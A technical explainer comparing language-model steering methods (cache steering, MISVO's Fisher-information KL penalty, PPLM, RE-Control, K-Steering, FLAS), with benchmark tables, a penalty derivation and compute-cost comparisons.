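Even cache steering can be too strong. Belitsky and colleagues used it to give a 360-million-parameter model five styles of reasoning, three of which appeared in at least 90% of responses. For a style that begins by stating a strategy, half of the responses repeated "Strategy:" in a loop, the same kind of failure as PPLM's "experiment experiment". The researchers suggest that the coefficients, which they hadn't tuned for each style, were too large.

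### Benchmark results and latency

The main experiment tested six models, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters, on four reasoning benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), and PIQA (knowledge of physical situations). For each comparison, the table shows the number of models on which cache steering had the higher accuracy. In all comparisons except the last, the models choose the most likely token at each step.

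| Benchmark | Against no steering | Against "Let's think step by step" | Against activation steering | Against no steering, with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| PIQA | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Total | 20 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

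Cache steering improved ARC-Challenge accuracy by 2.6 points on average but GSM8K accuracy by only 0.1. The small GSM8K gain is odd because cache steering encourages step-by-step reasoning, which should help most with arithmetic problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.8 points, though the two methods did about equally well overall.

The gains are also small compared with the effect of the settings. On ARC-Challenge with Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy from 53.7% to 55.0%. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 55.7% depending on the number of prompt pairs, and it fell below 52% with value coefficients above 8. Belitsky and colleagues describe this as stable, and it is more stable than activation steering, which can cause complete breakdowns. But a poorly chosen setting could still cancel the benefit.

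Steering worked better on Llama 3.1 70B, where it raised accuracy on part of the MATH benchmark from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, steering and the prompt each raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%, and using them together raised it to 48.0%.

Cache steering makes its edit only once, so it adds almost nothing to the time per token. On one H100 GPU, plain decoding and cache steering both took about 10 milliseconds per token, while activation steering took about 15. But responses with cache steering were between 1.8 and 4 times as long as those without it. Phi-4-mini's average rose from 108 tokens to 329, so at 10 milliseconds per token a response would take 3.3 seconds instead of 1.1. Some of the extra length is the reasoning that the method is meant to produce.

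### A penalty based on the change in probabilities

Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO) changes a different part of PPLM, the penalty that keeps the steered model close to the original. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts but not PPLM, so this comparison is also based on how the two methods work.

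Like RE-Control, MISVO adds a vector uₜ to the last hidden state at each position t. It aims to maximise

(expected reward) − λ · KL(steered responses ‖ unsteered responses)

With no limit on how the model could change, the best distribution would give each response y a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(R(y)/λ)

where R(y) is its reward. If the reward is log p(a|y) and λ is 1, this is p(y) · p(a|y), the Bayesian target that PPLM started from. A smaller λ raises p(a|y) to a higher power. At PPLM's published weight of 0.01 the power would be 100.

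Suppose two responses are equally likely without steering and have attribute probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Under Bayes' rule, the first becomes 1.125 times as likely as the second. Raising that ratio to the hundredth power makes it about 130,000. This calculation doesn't match PPLM exactly, because PPLM's penalty covers only the next token, but it helps explain why a weight of 0.01 restrains the steering so little.

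MISVO can't reach the ideal distribution exactly because it can add only one vector per position. It also approximates the penalty to save compute.

### Deriving the Fisher penalty

Adding u to the hidden state changes the logits by δ = Wu. If the unsteered probability of token i is pᵢ, the steered probability is

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ exp(δᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ)

The logarithm of p̃ᵢ/pᵢ is therefore δᵢ − log Z, and averaging it over the steered distribution gives the exact divergence:

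KL(p̃‖p) = Σᵢ p̃ᵢδᵢ − log Z

Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of δ under the unsteered probabilities. When δ is small, the first term is approximately μ + σ², because steering gives more weight to tokens with a larger δ. The second term, log Z, is approximately μ + ½σ². Subtracting leaves

KL(p̃‖p) ≈ ½σ² = ½uᵀFu

with

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

The matrix F is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction of u. The gradient of the penalty is Fu, and computing it takes only multiplications with the output layer.

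In the three-word example, the first update was (−0.354, 0.354). It raised the logit of "lab" by 0.354, lowered that of "cake" by the same amount, and left "the" unchanged. Half the variance of those changes is 0.037, close to the exact divergence of 0.040.

An edit of (0.354, 0.354) has the same length, but it raises all three logits by 0.354. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the Fisher penalty for this edit is zero. A penalty on the length of u would be the same for both edits.

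The Fisher approximation fails for large edits. Making the first update ten times larger raises the estimate a hundredfold, to 3.7, but the exact divergence is only about 1.5. Entesari and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to small edits.

### What a one-token penalty leaves out

The divergence between whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the *steered* model writes. An edit at one position therefore affects the total both by changing the probabilities of the next token and, through the token chosen, by changing which text the model continues.

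Suppose "research" and "recipe" are equally likely next words. Later steering adds 0.1 nats of divergence after "research", but 2 nats after "recipe", because it has to push toward words that are unlikely in that sentence. A penalty on the whole response would therefore favour "research", while a penalty on only the current token treats the two words alike.

PPLM's penalty omits this second effect. It also omits the edited cache's influence on later tokens, which doesn't arise in MISVO because its edits never enter the cache.

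MISVO's Fisher penalty omits the second effect too, but Entesari and colleagues prove a limit on the error. The retained part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to the size of the edits, while the omitted part shrinks at least as fast as their square. Halving every edit halves the retained part and cuts the limit on the omitted part to a quarter. For small enough edits, the simple penalty therefore gives nearly the same gradient as the full one. The limit grows with the number of later tokens, so it is looser for long responses.

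### How MISVO searches

MISVO doesn't need a reward that it can differentiate. It uses REINFORCE, the sampling technique that Dathathri and colleagues rejected as too slow for PPLM:

1. Start with every uₜ at zero and generate K complete responses.
2. Score each response and subtract the average score of the others.
3. At each position, move uₜ toward tokens from responses with above-average scores and away from tokens in the rest.
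4. Subtract λFuₜ, which pulls the edit back where it has changed the probabilities most.
5. Repeat for N rounds and return the best response found in any of them.

The program estimates F from the first round, before any steering, and reuses that estimate throughout.

MISVO works just as well with a reward such as the share of software tests a program passes as it does with a neural network's score. But if all K programs fail every test, each score equals the average of the others, so MISVO learns nothing from that round.

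MISVO also has few rewards to learn from. With Llama 3 8B, it uses 1,024 rewards to adjust 4,096 numbers at each of up to 512 positions, about 2.1 million numbers in total. The edit uₜ is the same for every response, even though the fortieth token may fall in the middle of a list in one response and at the start of a sentence in another. Each edit can therefore capture only what helps at its position across many different texts.

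### MISVO's rewards

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with two other methods that generated the same number of responses. Best-of-N reranks responses without steering the model, like the BR variant in the PPLM paper. AISP, the method from the 2025 paper on importance sampling, tries random edits to the last hidden state and combines them, giving more weight to those that earned high rewards.

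The first four rows below show reward model scores on 500 SHP prompts. The last three show the percentage of tests passed on 120 MBPP+ programming problems. For AISP, the programming rows use the better of two settings.

| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP | Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP | Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
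| SHP | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ | LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| MBPP+ | Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| MBPP+ | Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

Entesari and colleagues count MISVO as best in six of the seven settings, but in one of the six, Llama 3 8B on MBPP+, its published score is the same as that of best-of-N. The programming results also varied by 1.4 to 2.7 points between runs, about as much as some of the gains.

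On both tasks, the researchers evaluated the results with the same score that guided the search. The SHP figures therefore don't show that people would prefer MISVO's answers, as Entesari and colleagues acknowledge. The MBPP+ figures apply to a user who already has the tests and can check hundreds of programs against them.

A separate test on 100 SHP prompts measured how far each method moved LFM2.5's token probabilities from their original values. The test used responses written by the unsteered model and summed the divergence over each response.

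| Method | Reward | Total length of edits | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | none | none |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |

The Fisher penalty made the edits 28% shorter than they were without a penalty, and it also shifted them toward directions that change the probabilities less. Shortening the edits without changing their directions would have cut the divergence to about 83, but it fell to 47.5.

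The reward differences are less certain. Rewards varied by about 3 points from prompt to prompt, so the 0.29 gap between MISVO and unpenalised steering could be due to chance. The penalty on length allowed almost no steering, and a smaller weight might have worked better.

### MISVO's time and memory

The two smaller models used 16 rounds of 16 responses, or 256 per prompt. Llama 3 and Phi-4 used 32 rounds of 32, or 1,024 per prompt. Entesari and colleagues timed the 256-response setting on one H200 GPU, with responses of up to 512 tokens.

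| Model | Method | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Best-of-N | 24.4 s | 3.7 GB |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | AISP | 43.3 s | 3.5 GB |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | MISVO | 49.3 s | 10.7 GB |
| Gemma 3 4B | Best-of-N | 79.1 s | 12.2 GB |
| Gemma 3 4B | AISP | 195.7 s | 10.5 GB |
| Gemma 3 4B | MISVO | 167.1 s | 38.8 GB |

MISVO took about twice as long as best-of-N to produce the same number of responses. Best-of-N could have sampled more than 500 responses in that time, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of responses somewhat favors MISVO. MISVO also uses extra memory, partly for stored hidden states and partly for arrays with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

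MISVO is therefore steadier than PPLM but still needs a lot of computation. It generates at least 256 tokens for each token it delivers, while PPLM uses 62 units of computation for a single sentiment passage, or 620 with reranking. MISVO makes sense when one good answer is worth a minute of computation and a reliable automatic score exists.

### Steering compared with prompting

GPT-2 couldn't reliably follow an instruction such as "write about science", so prompting wasn't a serious rival to PPLM in 2019. Instruction-tuned models can follow such instructions, so a steering method now has to do better than prompting. In the K-Steering experiments, Oozeer and colleagues prompted the models to answer in each tone or style to build the CAA vectors, but they didn't include those prompted answers as a baseline.

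AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), makes that comparison on two Gemma 2 models. A language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing a requested concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. This penalises steering that forces a concept into the text at the expense of the answer. Prompting beat all the steering methods in the original tests.

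The 2026 FLAS paper challenges that result, reporting that its flow-based method beats prompting. The flow moves the model's activations in several small steps, and a trained network computes each step's direction from the current activation. Different tokens therefore receive different edits, whereas a fixed steering vector pushes them all the same way. K-Steering also takes several steps that depend on the activation, but it gets each direction from a classifier's gradient.

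The table compares the methods, including the compute each uses relative to plain decoding. The compute figures for RE-Control and K-Steering are estimates based on the size of their networks.

| Method | What it edits | When it computes gradients | What it trains | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Cached keys and values in every layer | Before each token, through the whole language model | Nothing for a word list, one linear layer for a classifier | 11 for a word list, 62 for sentiment |
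| RE-Control | The last hidden state | Before each token, through the value function only | A value function with about 34 million parameters | 1, plus about 0.01 per update |
| K-Steering | Hidden states in one or more layers | During each pass, through the classifier only | A classifier with about 1 million parameters | Slightly above 1 with one step |
| KV cache steering | Keys and values of one prompt token in every layer | Never | Nothing, but it averages activations from prompt pairs | About 1, with longer responses |
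| MISVO | The last hidden state at each position | After each round of responses, through the output layer only | Nothing in advance, but it fits new vectors for every prompt | At least 256, or 1,024 for the larger models |
| FLAS | Activations, in several steps | While training the flow | A flow network | Depends on the flow's size and number of steps |
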